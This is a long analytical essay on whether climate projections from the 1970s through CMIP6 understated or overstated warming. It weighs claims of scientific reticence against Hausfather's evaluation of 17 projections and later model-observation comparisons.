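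In a 1978 paper, the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people who called the paper alarmist seemed more authoritative, and he thought they were also better at getting research money. He called this suspected pattern the John Mercer effect. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper at a workshop. This is only Hansen's account of a single grant, but it runs against the common claim that alarming findings help scientists get funding.

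Hansen also recalls a 1989 conference at which participants discussed his testimony to Congress that human-made warming had begun. Someone told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a "secret ballot" most of those present would say the greenhouse warming was probably there. Another complained that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". These remarks are unusually direct evidence that scientists' private views were more alarming than their public ones. But they concern whether warming had become detectable, and a scientist reluctant to announce that could still publish an honest projection for 2050.

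Hansen's own alternative figure shows why colleagues might hesitate for ordinary scientific reasons. He supposed that the ice sheets add 1 centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this contribution doubles every ten years. By 2095 the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres,

or about 5 metres, half of it in the final decade. Almost everything depends on the doubling time. If the contribution doubles every 20 years instead, the total is only about half a metre. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove his choice of ten years, but was confident that it was far better than assuming a linear response. In a discussion on RealClimate (2008), researchers who had tried to put an upper limit on the rise agreed that very high rates were worth considering. They objected to presenting such a hypothesis as a supported theory before anyone had tested it.

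Hansen conceded that he saw no way to prove reticence existed. He also considered it "fine for the IPCC", whose authority rests on its caution, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a plainer report alongside the IPCC's. In *Dangerous Reticence* (2016), he recounts withdrawing a paper from the academy's journal after an editorial board member objected that the word "dangerous" was a value judgment. Removing such words makes a paper sound calmer without changing its numbers.

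### One-sided criticism

A scientific consensus could also understate a danger even if no one deliberately lowered an estimate. Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, suggest that this happens when critics attack only one kind of result. If industry-funded experts search every alarming study for mistakes and leave the reassuring ones alone, scientists will correct the errors that exaggerate the danger, but errors that understate it will survive. Scientists who then weigh both sets of studies fairly will trust the unexamined ones too much.

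The idea came from forestry. The historian Paul Hirt found that the US timber industry hired skilled experts to challenge research that favoured less logging, while optimistic estimates received little scrutiny. The accepted figure for sustainable logging ended up more than twice as high as later research could justify. Hirt thought the scientists may well have believed they were giving their best estimates.

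To test the idea on climate, Freudenburg and Muselli collected articles about new scientific findings that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* published in 1998–2002 and 2008. They included only the two coldest and two hottest months of each year, when editors are most interested in climate stories. Of 137 articles, 117 reported that climate change or its consequences were worse than scientists had thought. Another 15 reported findings in line with expectations, and only five reported findings that were better than expected.

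If the consensus were unbiased, surprises should be roughly as likely to be good as bad, so a ratio of 23 to 1 is striking. However, journalists chose the sample. Freudenburg and Muselli considered these newspapers a demanding test because earlier research had found that they exaggerated doubts about human-caused warming. But a newspaper can give too much space to people who deny warming and still prefer studies with frightening results, which make better stories. Most of the articles were also about the implications of climate change, and only 40 covered its observed effects. Freudenburg and Muselli call for caution and for tests that sample the science in other ways.

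Brysse and colleagues accept that outside criticism may contribute to the bias, but they doubt that it is the main cause, because the fiercest attacks were in the United States while IPCC authors come from all over the world. Comparing projections by country could test this. If criticism were the main cause, American scientists should have produced lower projections than colleagues in countries where the attacks were rare.

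### Cautious words and neglected temperatures

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted the terms that express certainty in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. They found 3,191, of which 1,979 were statements of confidence, such as "medium confidence", and 1,212 were statements of likelihood, such as "very likely". In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and the average was 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Terms from the top of the confidence or likelihood scale were rare throughout the report.

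They describe this tone as "remarkably conservative" and give three reasons for it. The IPCC's guidelines ask authors to report every source of uncertainty, the climate is complicated, and political attacks make mistakes more damaging. The first two would produce hesitant language even without fear. The count also leaves out some of the most certain findings, because the guidelines let authors state established facts without uncertainty terms.

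Hesitant language does not make an estimate low. "Medium confidence" in a projected rise of 0.5 metres allows for 0.3 metres as well as 0.8. Authors can also be overconfident in the same vocabulary, as in the mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers would melt away by 2035, which was labelled "very likely".

Caution could also affect which futures scientists choose to study. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared how often IPCC reports mentioned different amounts of warming with how probable each amount was. Warming of 1.5 and 2 °C appeared far more often than its probability justified, while 3 °C and above was "severely neglected". A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, dates the shift from the fifth assessment, published in 2013–14.

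In an online discussion of *Betting on the best case*, a critic pointed out that studies of climate impacts usually identify hot futures by scenario name, so a search for "4 °C" misses papers that refer only to RCP8.5. The critic said almost the entire impacts literature compares that scenario with a much milder one. Governments also made 1.5 and 2 °C their targets in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which is reason enough to study those levels closely. If researchers do neglect hotter futures, policymakers may know too little about life at 4 °C, but projections of how much warming a given scenario will bring could still be accurate.

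### What the interviews leave open

To show that a scientist shaded an estimate, we would need her private and published figures from the same time. Shanklin's remark comes closest, but he made it in 2009, about other people's reports, and gave no numbers. Surveys can supply private figures. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite one by Horton and colleagues (2014), in which sea-level experts gave likely ranges whose lower ends were more than 10 centimetres above the IPCC's. But the surveyed experts were not the same group as the IPCC's authors, so the gap could reflect honest disagreement between the two groups.

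The choice of cases is another weakness. Brysse and colleagues picked two episodes that illustrated their hypothesis, and Oppenheimer had publicly criticised the ice-sheet decision before he helped to study it. That doesn't make the interviews unreliable, and the article reports the IPCC authors' defence fairly. But researchers can't tell from two cases picked this way how often scientists err on the side of least drama. To find out, they would have to pick assessments without knowing how the projections turned out, and look equally hard for authors who had resisted reassuring results. The 1990 projections, which came out too high, would have been an obvious case to include.

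Interviews are better at revealing procedure. Scientific American's *Climate Science Predictions Prove Too Conservative* put the accusation of bias to Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, then a vice-chair of the IPCC. He replied that the IPCC's mandate is to assess where there is consensus and, where there is none, "to reflect the full diversity of views that are scientifically valid". But he accepted that the process is inherently conservative because teams of authors must agree on every text. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author in 2001 and 2007, expected this problem to be worse in the next report because each chapter would have 14 or 15 lead authors instead of ten.

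Brysse, O'Reilly, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and three co-authors developed this point in a book, *Discerning Experts* (2019), which covers assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They argue that assessors feel a need to speak with one voice. Suppose eight of ten assessors expect a sea-level rise of 0.3 to 0.6 metres and the other two think it could reach 1.5 metres. All ten can agree that 0.3 to 0.6 metres is plausible, so that range is the most likely to end up in the report. If the two dissenters had instead thought the rise could be as small as 0.1 metres, reporting only the agreed range would have cut off the low end. Seeking agreement therefore makes a projection less alarming only when the dissenters think the outcome could be worse than the majority expects. This is probably the case for ice sheets, where the worst outcomes lie much further from the central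 estimate than the best ones.

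## How the temperature projections of 1970 to 2001 turned out

Any consistent caution or exaggeration in climate projections should be visible in a sample that nobody chose for its results. Hausfather and colleagues came close to such a sample by including every projection that met a set rule. They searched for papers up to the early 1990s that projected global temperatures for at least two points in time and gave the matching carbon dioxide concentrations. Eleven papers qualified, and because some contained several scenarios, they supplied 14 projections. Most later modelling fed into the IPCC's assessments, and the main projections from its 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports bring the total to 17.

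The team wanted to answer sceptics, and Hausfather said in Popular Science's *Early climate change models held up better than you think* that he and several co-authors were tired of hearing that models always overestimate warming. Comparing old projections with observed temperatures can reveal underestimates just as well. It is also a harder test than simulating past temperatures, because modellers can adjust the uncertain parts of a model to match temperatures they already know, which nobody in 1975 could do for the temperatures of 2005.

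### Ten out of seventeen

The early papers used energy balance models, which reduce the planet to a few equations for heat gained and lost. From 1988 the papers used general circulation models, which simulate the movement of the atmosphere and, in later versions, the oceans. The IPCC's first three reports returned to simple models, tuned to imitate the complex ones, because few runs of the complex models existed.

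Each comparison runs from the year of publication to 2017, when the team's estimates of forcing stopped, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years was too short for a very informative comparison. They used five records of observed temperatures, from NASA, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, two British institutions working together, the research group Berkeley Earth, and the researchers Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way.

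They then calculated the difference between projected and observed warming, with a 95% confidence interval. If the interval included zero, they called the projection "consistent" with observations. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four showed too much warming, and three showed too little.

They repeated the comparison for warming per unit of forcing. The table gives skill scores in brackets, where 1 means perfect agreement and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change.

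| Projection | Years compared | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | consistent (0.84) | consistent (0.51) |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | consistent (0.91) | too strong (0.41) |
| Benson 1970 | 1970–2000 | consistent (0.78) | consistent (0.63) |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | too cool (0.19) | too weak (0.42) |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | consistent (0.83) | consistent (0.83) |
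| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | consistent (0.85) | consistent (0.72) |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | too warm (0.67) | consistent (0.79) |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | too warm (0.76) | consistent (0.82) |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | consistent (0.93) | consistent (0.74) |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | too cool (0.77) | consistent (0.87) |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | 1988–2017 | too warm (0.38) | consistent (0.81) |
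| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | too warm (0.48) | consistent (0.79) |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | 1988–2017 | too cool (0.66) | too strong (0.28) |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | consistent (0.63) | consistent (0.86) |
| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 1993–2017 | consistent (0.71) | consistent (0.87) |
| IPCC 1995 | 1995–2017 | consistent (0.73) | consistent (0.66) |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | consistent (0.81) | consistent (0.76) |

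The economist Matthew Lilley, quoted in Bet On It's *Epstein Audit I*, worked out that the skill score is roughly

1 − |projected trend − observed trend| ÷ observed trend.

A score of 0.76 therefore means an error of about 24%, either too high or too low. Lilley objects that the score doesn't help determine whether models exaggerated warming. That is true of the score alone, but for many of the projections, other figures show the direction of the error.

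He also complains that the confidence intervals are far too wide, which makes it easy for a projection to count as consistent. Whether or not he is right, a projection can be consistent without being accurate. The IPCC's 1990 projection counted as consistent even though it was about 37% too warm, while Schneider and Thompson's, which was only about 24% too warm, did not. Their projection covers nine more years, and a longer record leaves less room for the climate's own fluctuations to explain a mismatch.

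### Warming per unit of forcing

In nine of the 17 projections, forcing grew at a rate within the range estimated from observations. In the other eight it grew too fast or too slowly, so the temperatures alone are weak evidence of how well the models worked.

The implied TCR gets around this. For each projection, Hausfather and colleagues matched every year's modelled temperature with that year's forcing from human activities and fitted a straight line through the points. The slope is the warming per watt per square metre. They then scaled it to the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, for which they used 3.7 watts per square metre throughout:

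implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

For example, if the world warms by 0.5 °C while forcing rises by 1.1 watts per square metre, the implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.7 °C. To estimate the real-world value, the team combined each of the five temperature records with 1,000 possible histories of forcing, to allow for the uncertainty about aerosols. The resulting 5,000 combinations gave a range for the observed TCR.

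On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Mitchell's projection and Hansen's scenario C responded too strongly. Rasool and Schneider's projection responded too weakly, for the technical reasons Schneider later identified. The projections by Nordhaus and by Schneider and Thompson, along with Hansen's scenarios A, B and 2a, had been inconsistent with observations but were consistent on this measure.

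The method assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, which is reasonable only if forcing grows steadily. The team left out volcanic eruptions, which change forcing too abruptly, and changes in the sun. Scenario C also breaks the assumption, because its forcing stays roughly constant after 2000 while the model keeps warming as its ocean adjusts to earlier forcing. Dividing that warming by almost no extra forcing makes the response look very large. Gavin Schmidt acknowledges that the correction "does not work well" there, so one of the two "too strong" results is weak evidence about the model.

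### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

Hansen's 1988 projections became famous because he presented them to Congress. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. Hansen and his co-authors expected A to end up "on the high side of reality" and called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Dividing one by the other gives

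1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21.

With the right forcing, the model would have been about 21% too warm, which matches its skill score of 0.79. The wrong forcing therefore explains somewhat more than half of the overestimate. The remaining 21% is still an overestimate, but it is small enough, given the uncertainties, for the model to count as consistent.

The carbon dioxide levels in scenario B were close to those that occurred. The excess came mainly from methane and from halocarbons, industrial gases that include the ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Governments cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and methane grew more slowly than expected.

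The same arithmetic makes the model look about 18% too weak in scenario A, because the skill score implies about 62% too much warming while forcing grew 97% too fast (1.62 ÷ 1.97 = 0.82). Yet the same model looks 21% too strong in B and 72% too strong in C. When forcing grows quickly, as in A, the ocean delays a larger share of the warming, and when forcing stops growing, it delays a smaller share. Scenario B is the best guide because its forcing was closest to reality. The spread also suggests that a 20% difference in any single projection means little.

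Patrick Michaels, a long-standing critic of Hansen, had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the model forecast far too much warming. In *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, he points out that Hansen called scenario A "Business As Usual". The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., commenting under Schmidt's article, thought it didn't matter which scenario Hansen preferred, because temperatures were lower than in both A and B. He is right about the temperatures, but testing whether Hansen understood how the climate responds to greenhouse gases requires first removing the extra methane and CFCs from the comparison.

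### The IPCC's 1990 projection

The IPCC's first report had a similar but larger problem. Hausfather and colleagues found that its projected forcing grew 55% faster than actual forcing. *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, puts the increase in forcing from 1990 to 2017 at 1.6 watts per square metre in the projection and 1.1 in the observations. The IPCC's 2013 report had already noted that methane and nitrous oxide were increasing more slowly than earlier scenarios assumed.

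The projection was about 37% too warm, but its forcing was about 55% too high. Per unit of forcing, the 1990 model therefore produced about 88% of the observed warming (1.37 ÷ 1.55), so its response was if anything slightly too weak. That fits the account of its design on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics. The IPCC's best estimate of ECS in 1990 was 2.5 °C, but scientists then overestimated the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, by today's figures. With the modern forcing figure, the same model would warm by only about 2.1 °C, well below today's best estimate of 3 °C. Some of the excess forcing may therefore have come from an error in the physics as well as in the emissions estimates, and it partly offset the model's weak response.

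David Frame and Dáithí Stone tested the same projection in 2012, about halfway through its course. The IPCC's best estimate had been 1.1 °C of warming between 1990 and 2030. At a constant rate, that would have meant 0.55 °C by 2010, but the world had warmed by 0.39 °C, according to The Conversation's *20 years on, climate change predictions have come true*. By this measure, the projection was 0.16 °C too high. Assuming a constant rate probably overstates the error a little, because the projected warming sped up over time.

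*Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming* (dana1981, 2012) describes how Frame and Stone found the cause of the forecast error. They built a simple model like the one from 1990, with similar settings, and gave it the greenhouse gas forcing that had actually occurred. The model's warming came close to the observations. To estimate natural drift, they also took 587 stretches of 21 years from simulations with constant forcing. In 90% of them, the temperature changed by less than about 0.19 °C. Natural drift could therefore hardly explain the 0.39 °C of warming, but it could explain the whole forecast error of 0.16 °C.

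Frame and Stone concluded that in 1990 "we understood the climate system well enough to make credible statements" about the next couple of decades. They accepted that the projection might have been right partly for the wrong reasons. Their evidence supports that modest conclusion, but it can't rule out a bias in either direction because the uncertainty in the observed warming was ±0.20 °C.

The IPCC's 1990 report gave a central estimate of 1.8 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2030. In 2021 the IPCC expected 1.2 to 1.8 °C, which puts the original estimate at the top of the newer range. None of the five regions for which the 1990 report gave projections warmed more than projected. The Sahel, South Asia and southern Europe warmed within the range for the best estimate, and central North America and Australia warmed within or below it.

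### Why the 1970s models did so well

The projections from the 1970s were remarkably accurate for their time. Scientists had little observed warming to extrapolate, and many thought the world had been cooling for decades. But several of these models, including Mitchell's, succeeded partly because their errors cancelled out.

In some early models, the atmosphere adjusted immediately to new forcing. Without the delay that the ocean causes, a model warms too much in the short run. These models also included only carbon dioxide and left out methane, halocarbons and other gases, so their forcing was too small.

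In Mitchell's projection, the response to forcing was about 59% too strong. Nic Lewis, an independent researcher who often argues for low climate sensitivity, calculates that total forcing since 1970 has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model with carbon dioxide alone would therefore have had at most two-thirds of the real increase. Multiplying the two gives

1.59 × 0.67 = 1.07,

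which is within 10% of the observed warming, as the skill score of 0.91 says it should be.

Lewis argues that if the early models got both temperature and carbon dioxide right, their transient climate response must have been more than 50% too high. He is right about Mitchell. Manabe's response was also about 49% too high, although Hausfather and colleagues count it as consistent with observations because the uncertainty over those 30 years is so large. But Mitchell was the only modeller of the 1970s who projected carbon dioxide growth correctly. The others projected too much growth, which made up for some of the gases they left out. So they didn't need as strong a response to produce the right temperature. Broecker's was only about 28% too high, and Nordhaus's about 21%.

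The economist McKitrick (2020), whose wider criticism of the study appeared on Judith Curry's blog, lists the sensitivities these models used. Apart from Rasool and Schneider's 0.8 °C, they lie between 2.0 and 2.4 °C for doubled carbon dioxide. That range is too high for the immediate response, which the IPCC currently puts at 1.8 °C (TCR), and too low for the eventual warming, which it puts at 3 °C (ECS). Someone using Manabe's model would therefore have overestimated the effect of each unit of forcing over 30 years and underestimated it for the distant future.

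Sawyer's 1972 projection did well on both temperature and forcing, though Schmidt calls even that "somewhat fortuitous". The early models were still right about the main fact, that carbon dioxide would soon outweigh all other influences on global temperature. But a close match between projected and observed warming is weak evidence that a 1970s modeller had the right climate sensitivity, and even weaker evidence that he reported it without bias.

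### Air and water

Another error comes from comparing different measures of temperature. Models give the air temperature near the surface over both land and ocean. Observed records use air temperature over land but water temperature over the ocean, because ships and buoys have measured the water much more thoroughly. In models, the air over the sea warms slightly faster than the water.

Researchers have measured the effect by calculating the same mixture of air and water temperatures from newer models' output as the observations use. The resulting warming trend for 1970–2017 was about 7% (±5%) lower than the trend for air alone. Hausfather and colleagues couldn't make this correction for the older models, which have no output for water temperature, so all 17 projections probably look somewhat too warm. Taking 7% off the warming projected in Hansen's scenario B reduces its excess warming per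 unit of forcing from 21% to about 13%.

The correction moves every projection toward underestimation, including those that already look too cool, so it matters to anyone looking for a conservative bias. But the 7% figure itself comes from models. In its 2021 summary for policymakers, the IPCC accepted that warming in the two kinds of global temperature differs by at most 10%, and it had low confidence about which warms faster.

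### McKitrick's criticism

McKitrick calls the study interesting and valuable, but he doesn't think it can show that models respond correctly to forcing. His first objection is that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo and El Niño events affect the observed temperature trend. The eruption cooled the world for a couple of years near the start of the comparison, which makes the later warming look steeper. When McKitrick removed both effects from the Cowtan and Way record, the observed trend for 1988–2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Hansen's scenarios A and B, at 0.30 and 0.28, were then significantly too warm, and so was the IPCC's 1990 projection.

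This adjustment is sensible, but he should also have removed the volcanic eruption in scenarios B and C. The fall from 0.20 to 0.15 was not statistically significant in his own test. His results also concern warming over time, and Hausfather and colleagues already agree that scenarios A and B were too warm on that measure.

McKitrick's second objection is to the regression behind the implied TCR. Human forcing drifts upward without settling around a fixed trend line, a property statisticians call nonstationarity, while temperature, by his tests, does keep to a trend line. An ordinary regression of one on the other can then produce a slope that looks far more precise than it is. He instead compared year-to-year changes in temperature with year-to-year changes in forcing. Models and observations still agreed, but only because the uncertainty ranges had become so wide that the observed TCR could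 have been zero, negative or implausibly high. He concludes that the records are too short to estimate it.

McKitrick's warning about false precision is worth taking seriously, and is the opposite of Lilley's complaint that the intervals are too wide. But his alternative was almost bound to find nothing, because forcing rose by only about 0.04 watts per square metre a year, enough for roughly 0.02 °C of warming, and a single El Niño can change the global temperature by several times that. McKitrick admits that his method discards information about delayed effects. A reader replied under the post that it also treats temperature as a random walk, which makes no physical sense. A random walk can drift indefinitely, but a warmer planet loses more heat, which tends to return it towards balance.

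If McKitrick is right, these records can't show whether the models were accurate or exaggerated warming. As evidence that they exaggerated it, he relies on a 2018 paper by Lewis and Curry, who compared nineteenth-century temperatures with recent ones and got a lower TCR than models give. *Comment on “The Impact of Recent Forcing and Ocean Heat Uptake Data”*, by Cowtan and Jacobs, challenges that method.

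McKitrick also accuses the IPCC of relying on exaggerated forecasts of greenhouse gases. He cites a chart in the study's supplement in which most of the old projections overestimate carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. He was one of the five scientists who wrote the 2025 Department of Energy report, which used the same chart. Hausfather (2025) replied in *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research* that the group had ignored a more prominent chart of total forcing. Most models from before the mid-1980s underestimated total forcing because they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. Hausfather added that actual emissions have run near the middle of the scenarios that the IPCC used in 2001. Gavin (2025) reported in *DOE CWG Report “Moot”?* that the department disbanded the group in September 2025.

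Hausfather's answer holds for the 1970s projections but not for the 1990 one, in which the IPCC's total forcing was much too high. He did not address the statistical objection in that article. McKitrick says that in 2019 Hausfather promised to correct some equations in the supplement, though McKitrick doubted that any important result depended on them.

### Adding the years since 2017

The comparison stopped just before several very warm years. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* (2017, updated January 2026) extends it for Hansen's 1988 scenarios. From 1984 to 2025 the world warmed by 0.23 °C per decade, according to NASA's data. Hansen projected 0.35 °C per decade in Scenario A, 0.29 in B and 0.15 in C.

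Scenario B is now about 26% too warm, compared with 54% in the original study. The gap has narrowed, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one starts four years earlier and uses one temperature record instead of five. The update covers only temperature. Recalculating the implied TCR would also require forcing estimates for the added years, and sulphur pollution, which cools the planet, has been changing quickly.

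### Which way the errors point

Hausfather and colleagues found "no evidence" that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. In 2021 the IPCC drew a similar conclusion with medium confidence, because the studies agreed but the evidence was limited.

The count of four too warm and three too cool makes the misses look slightly more balanced than they were. Three of the seven come from Hansen's 1988 paper, in which scenarios A and C were meant as extremes. If we exclude the scenarios that Hansen's team thought less likely in 1981 and 1988, 14 projections remain. Ten are consistent with the observed warming, three are too warm, and only Rasool and Schneider's is too cool. When warming is measured per unit of forcing, 12 of the 14 are consistent, while Mitchell's is too high and Rasool and Schneider's is too low. If the forecasters had tended to err on the side of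 least drama, more of the temperature projections would have been too cool than too warm.

The evidence against a small bias is much weaker. The imaginary forecaster who believed 0.20 °C per decade but published 0.166 lowered her figure by 17%. Manabe's response was off by about 49% and still passed, so this kind of test could easily miss a bias of 17%. Averaging many projections can reveal smaller biases, but only if their errors are largely independent. These errors may not be, because the projections were all tested against the same planet's temperatures, mostly over the same few decades, and several share a model.

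Correcting for forcing also removes one possible source of bias, the choice of emissions scenario. A scientist who wanted to alarm people could choose a high scenario without changing the physics, and a timid one could choose a low scenario. The scenarios chosen in 1988 and 1990 had too much forcing. Most of those from the 1970s had too little, but only because the modellers left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

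The IPCC's 1995 projection is the best candidate for an underestimate. McKitrick puts the projected warming at 0.13 °C per decade, compared with 0.19 °C observed. The projection's forcing was within the observed range, so the shortfall probably came from the model's response or from natural fluctuations. The period was only 22 years, and whether the gap is statistically significant depends on the temperature record.

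The timing doesn't fit Neil Harris's suggestion that the attacks on Ben Santer over the 1995 report made later authors more cautious. The low projection was in the 1995 report, before the attacks. The 2001 report projected warming of 0.167 °C per decade, and the world warmed by about 0.17 °C per decade up to 2017.

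## Why the answer for newer climate models depends on the years compared

The models behind the IPCC's 2007, 2013 and 2021 reports can be tested against only about 10 to 25 years of later temperatures, and over so short a period the choice of years can determine the result. Around 2010, critics could show that the world was warming more slowly than most model runs projected. The same kind of comparison now shows it warming faster than the older of these models projected.

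### The slowdown of 1998 to 2012

After 1998 global warming seemed to slow down, which people called a "pause" or "hiatus". Michaels, Knappenberger and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the consistency between short-term global temperature trends*, tested whether the slowdown was consistent with climate models. They calculated the trend over every stretch of 5 to 15 years between 2001 and 2020 in 51 runs of 20 CMIP3 models. El Niños occur at different times in each run, so the trends vary widely. If the models are sound, the observed trend should usually fall within their range.

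For periods ending in December 2009, most observed trends were less steep than 80–95% of the model trends. In three of the five temperature records, two of them satellite records of the lower atmosphere, the trends over 8, 12 and 13 years were less steep than over 95% of them. Because carbon dioxide emissions had grown about as fast as the scenario assumed, Michaels and colleagues attributed much of the mismatch to "the internal workings of the models", possibly including too high a climate sensitivity.

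Their test was reasonable, but a short trend depends heavily on its first and last years. Suppose we fit a straight line to n yearly temperatures and then raise the first one by d degrees. The trend falls by

6d ÷ (n × (n + 1)) degrees per year.

If the first year is 0.2 °C too warm, a 12-year trend falls by about 0.08 °C per decade, a large part of the 0.20 that the models projected. A 56-year trend falls by only 0.004 °C per decade. The study's 12-year trend began in January 1998, during one of the strongest El Niños on record. In four of the five records, the trends over 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13 years were all below the 10th percentile. The exceptions within that range were the 10- and 11-year trends, which began in 2000 and 1999, when La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, was lowering global temperatures.

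In 2016 John Fyfe and colleagues examined the slowdown using the newer CMIP5 models and also found a gap between projected and observed warming. Zeke Hausfather gives two explanations for the gap in *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 article in Skeptical Science. One is a measurement error. Buoys were replacing ships as the main source of ocean temperatures, and because ships' readings run slightly warmer, the change made the ocean seem to warm more slowly than it did. The other is internal variability, especially in the Pacific, but its effect largely disappeared in the following years.

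Forcing also contributed, because the CMIP5 runs used historical forcing only up to 2005 and so missed several later small volcanic eruptions and an unusually quiet sun. Hausfather (2025) notes in *The great acceleration debate* that most of the slowdown disappears when researchers remove the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the observations. A 2018 analysis by Risbey and colleagues found that the slowdown was never statistically significant. The slowdown therefore did not show that the models were too sensitive.

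The episode also weakens some of the evidence for a conservative bias. Brysse and colleagues relied on a 2007 evaluation by Rahmstorf and colleagues, which found temperatures rising near the top of the IPCC's range. Michaels and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion partly because they had more recent data.

### Three generations of models

Hausfather compared observations up to 2025 with all three generations of models. In each case he used a middle-of-the-road scenario for the years after the historical forcing ends.

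| Models | Historical forcing ends | Warming since 1970 | Warming over recent periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2000 | about right | too slow; observed trends leave the models' 5–95% range for start years from about 2002–2004 |
| CMIP5 | 2005 | about 10% too fast | too slow; observed trends are above the 95th percentile over the last 18 years |
| CMIP6, all models | 2014 | about 23–25% too fast | about right from the mid-2000s, slightly too slow after that |
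| CMIP6, screened | 2014 | similar to CMIP5 | observed trends stay within the models' range |

From 2011 to 2025 the world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade, faster than the CMIP5 models projected. The gap is larger than the one during the slowdown, when the world warmed more slowly than the models projected.

The columns for warming since 1970 and for recent years test different things. Lewis finds CMIP5's close match since 1970 unsurprising because its modellers already knew about most of that warming. The objection is fair, but the CMIP6 modellers knew even more of the record, and many of their models still warmed too fast.

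Model runs come close to a real forecast only for the years after their historical forcing ends, which means 2001 onwards for CMIP3 and 2006 onwards for CMIP5. Over roughly those years, both generations have warmed more slowly than observed, which is some of the best evidence that climate models underestimated warming. But this result depends on ending the comparison in 2025. When Michaels and colleagues tested CMIP3 from January 2001 to December 2009, the models appeared to warm too fast.

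### The hot models

The CMIP6 average was too warm because some of its models had an ECS of more than 5 °C, far above the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. Researchers call these the "hot models". In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped relying on the plain average and produced its own assessed projections, which gave less weight to the hot models.

Hausfather and his co-authors proposed a simpler method in 2022. They kept only models whose TCR was between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, the range the IPCC considered likely. The full set of models passes 1.5 °C of warming in about 2025, and the screened set in about 2030. RealClimate uses the same screening in its yearly comparison.

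The screening rule excludes models with a TCR below 1.4 °C as well as the hot models, which had failed a test against past warming. This makes it a weak example of scientists avoiding drama, even though it removed the most alarming projections. Timid modellers would also be unlikely to publish an ECS above 5 °C. However, the screening makes the match since 1970 less impressive, because the IPCC had used observed warming to help set the TCR range.

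Some critics want to screen out more models. In *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century*, Scafetta (2024) argues that models with an ECS of 3 °C or less best reproduce the warming between the 1980s and 2012–2022. Under a middle scenario, these models project 1.7 to 3.1 °C of warming by 2080–2100, compared with 2.0 to 3.8 °C for models with an ECS of 2.5 to 4 °C. His comparison ended just before the record heat of 2023 and 2024. In *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, the climatologist Roy Spencer (2026) includes those years but starts in 1979. Two of his four datasets show warming of 0.205 °C per decade. In Hausfather's comparison, the start years that make CMIP6 look too warm run from 1970 to the early 1990s.

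The hot models might still turn out to be right if the recent rate of warming continues. Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell.

### Foster and Rahmstorf's test for acceleration

To find out whether warming has really sped up, researchers have to separate a lasting change from a run of warm years. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf tried to do this by removing three natural influences from five temperature records. They treated each month's temperature as

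slow trend + El Niño effect + volcanic effect + solar effect + noise.

They began by drawing a smooth curve through the temperatures, with each point based on about 20 years of data. They then estimated how much of each month's difference from the curve followed an El Niño index, volcanic particles in the air and the number of sunspots, allowing for delays of some months. After subtracting these effects from the temperatures, they drew a new curve and repeated the procedure. By the fourth repetition, the adjustments were changing by less than 0.01 °C.

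They then asked whether a straight line adequately described the adjusted temperatures since 1970. They compared it with a steadily curving line and with a line that had a single bend, placed wherever it fitted best. Choosing the date freely makes it easier to find a bend by luck, so they used simulated records with steady warming to see how large a bend chance alone could produce.

Both tests showed acceleration in all five records, with more than 98% confidence. The warming trend steepened in 2013 or early 2014. When Foster and Rahmstorf left out 2023 and 2024, the steepening was significant at the 95% level in only two of the five records. In the unadjusted temperatures, neither test showed acceleration at the 95% level, even with those two years included.

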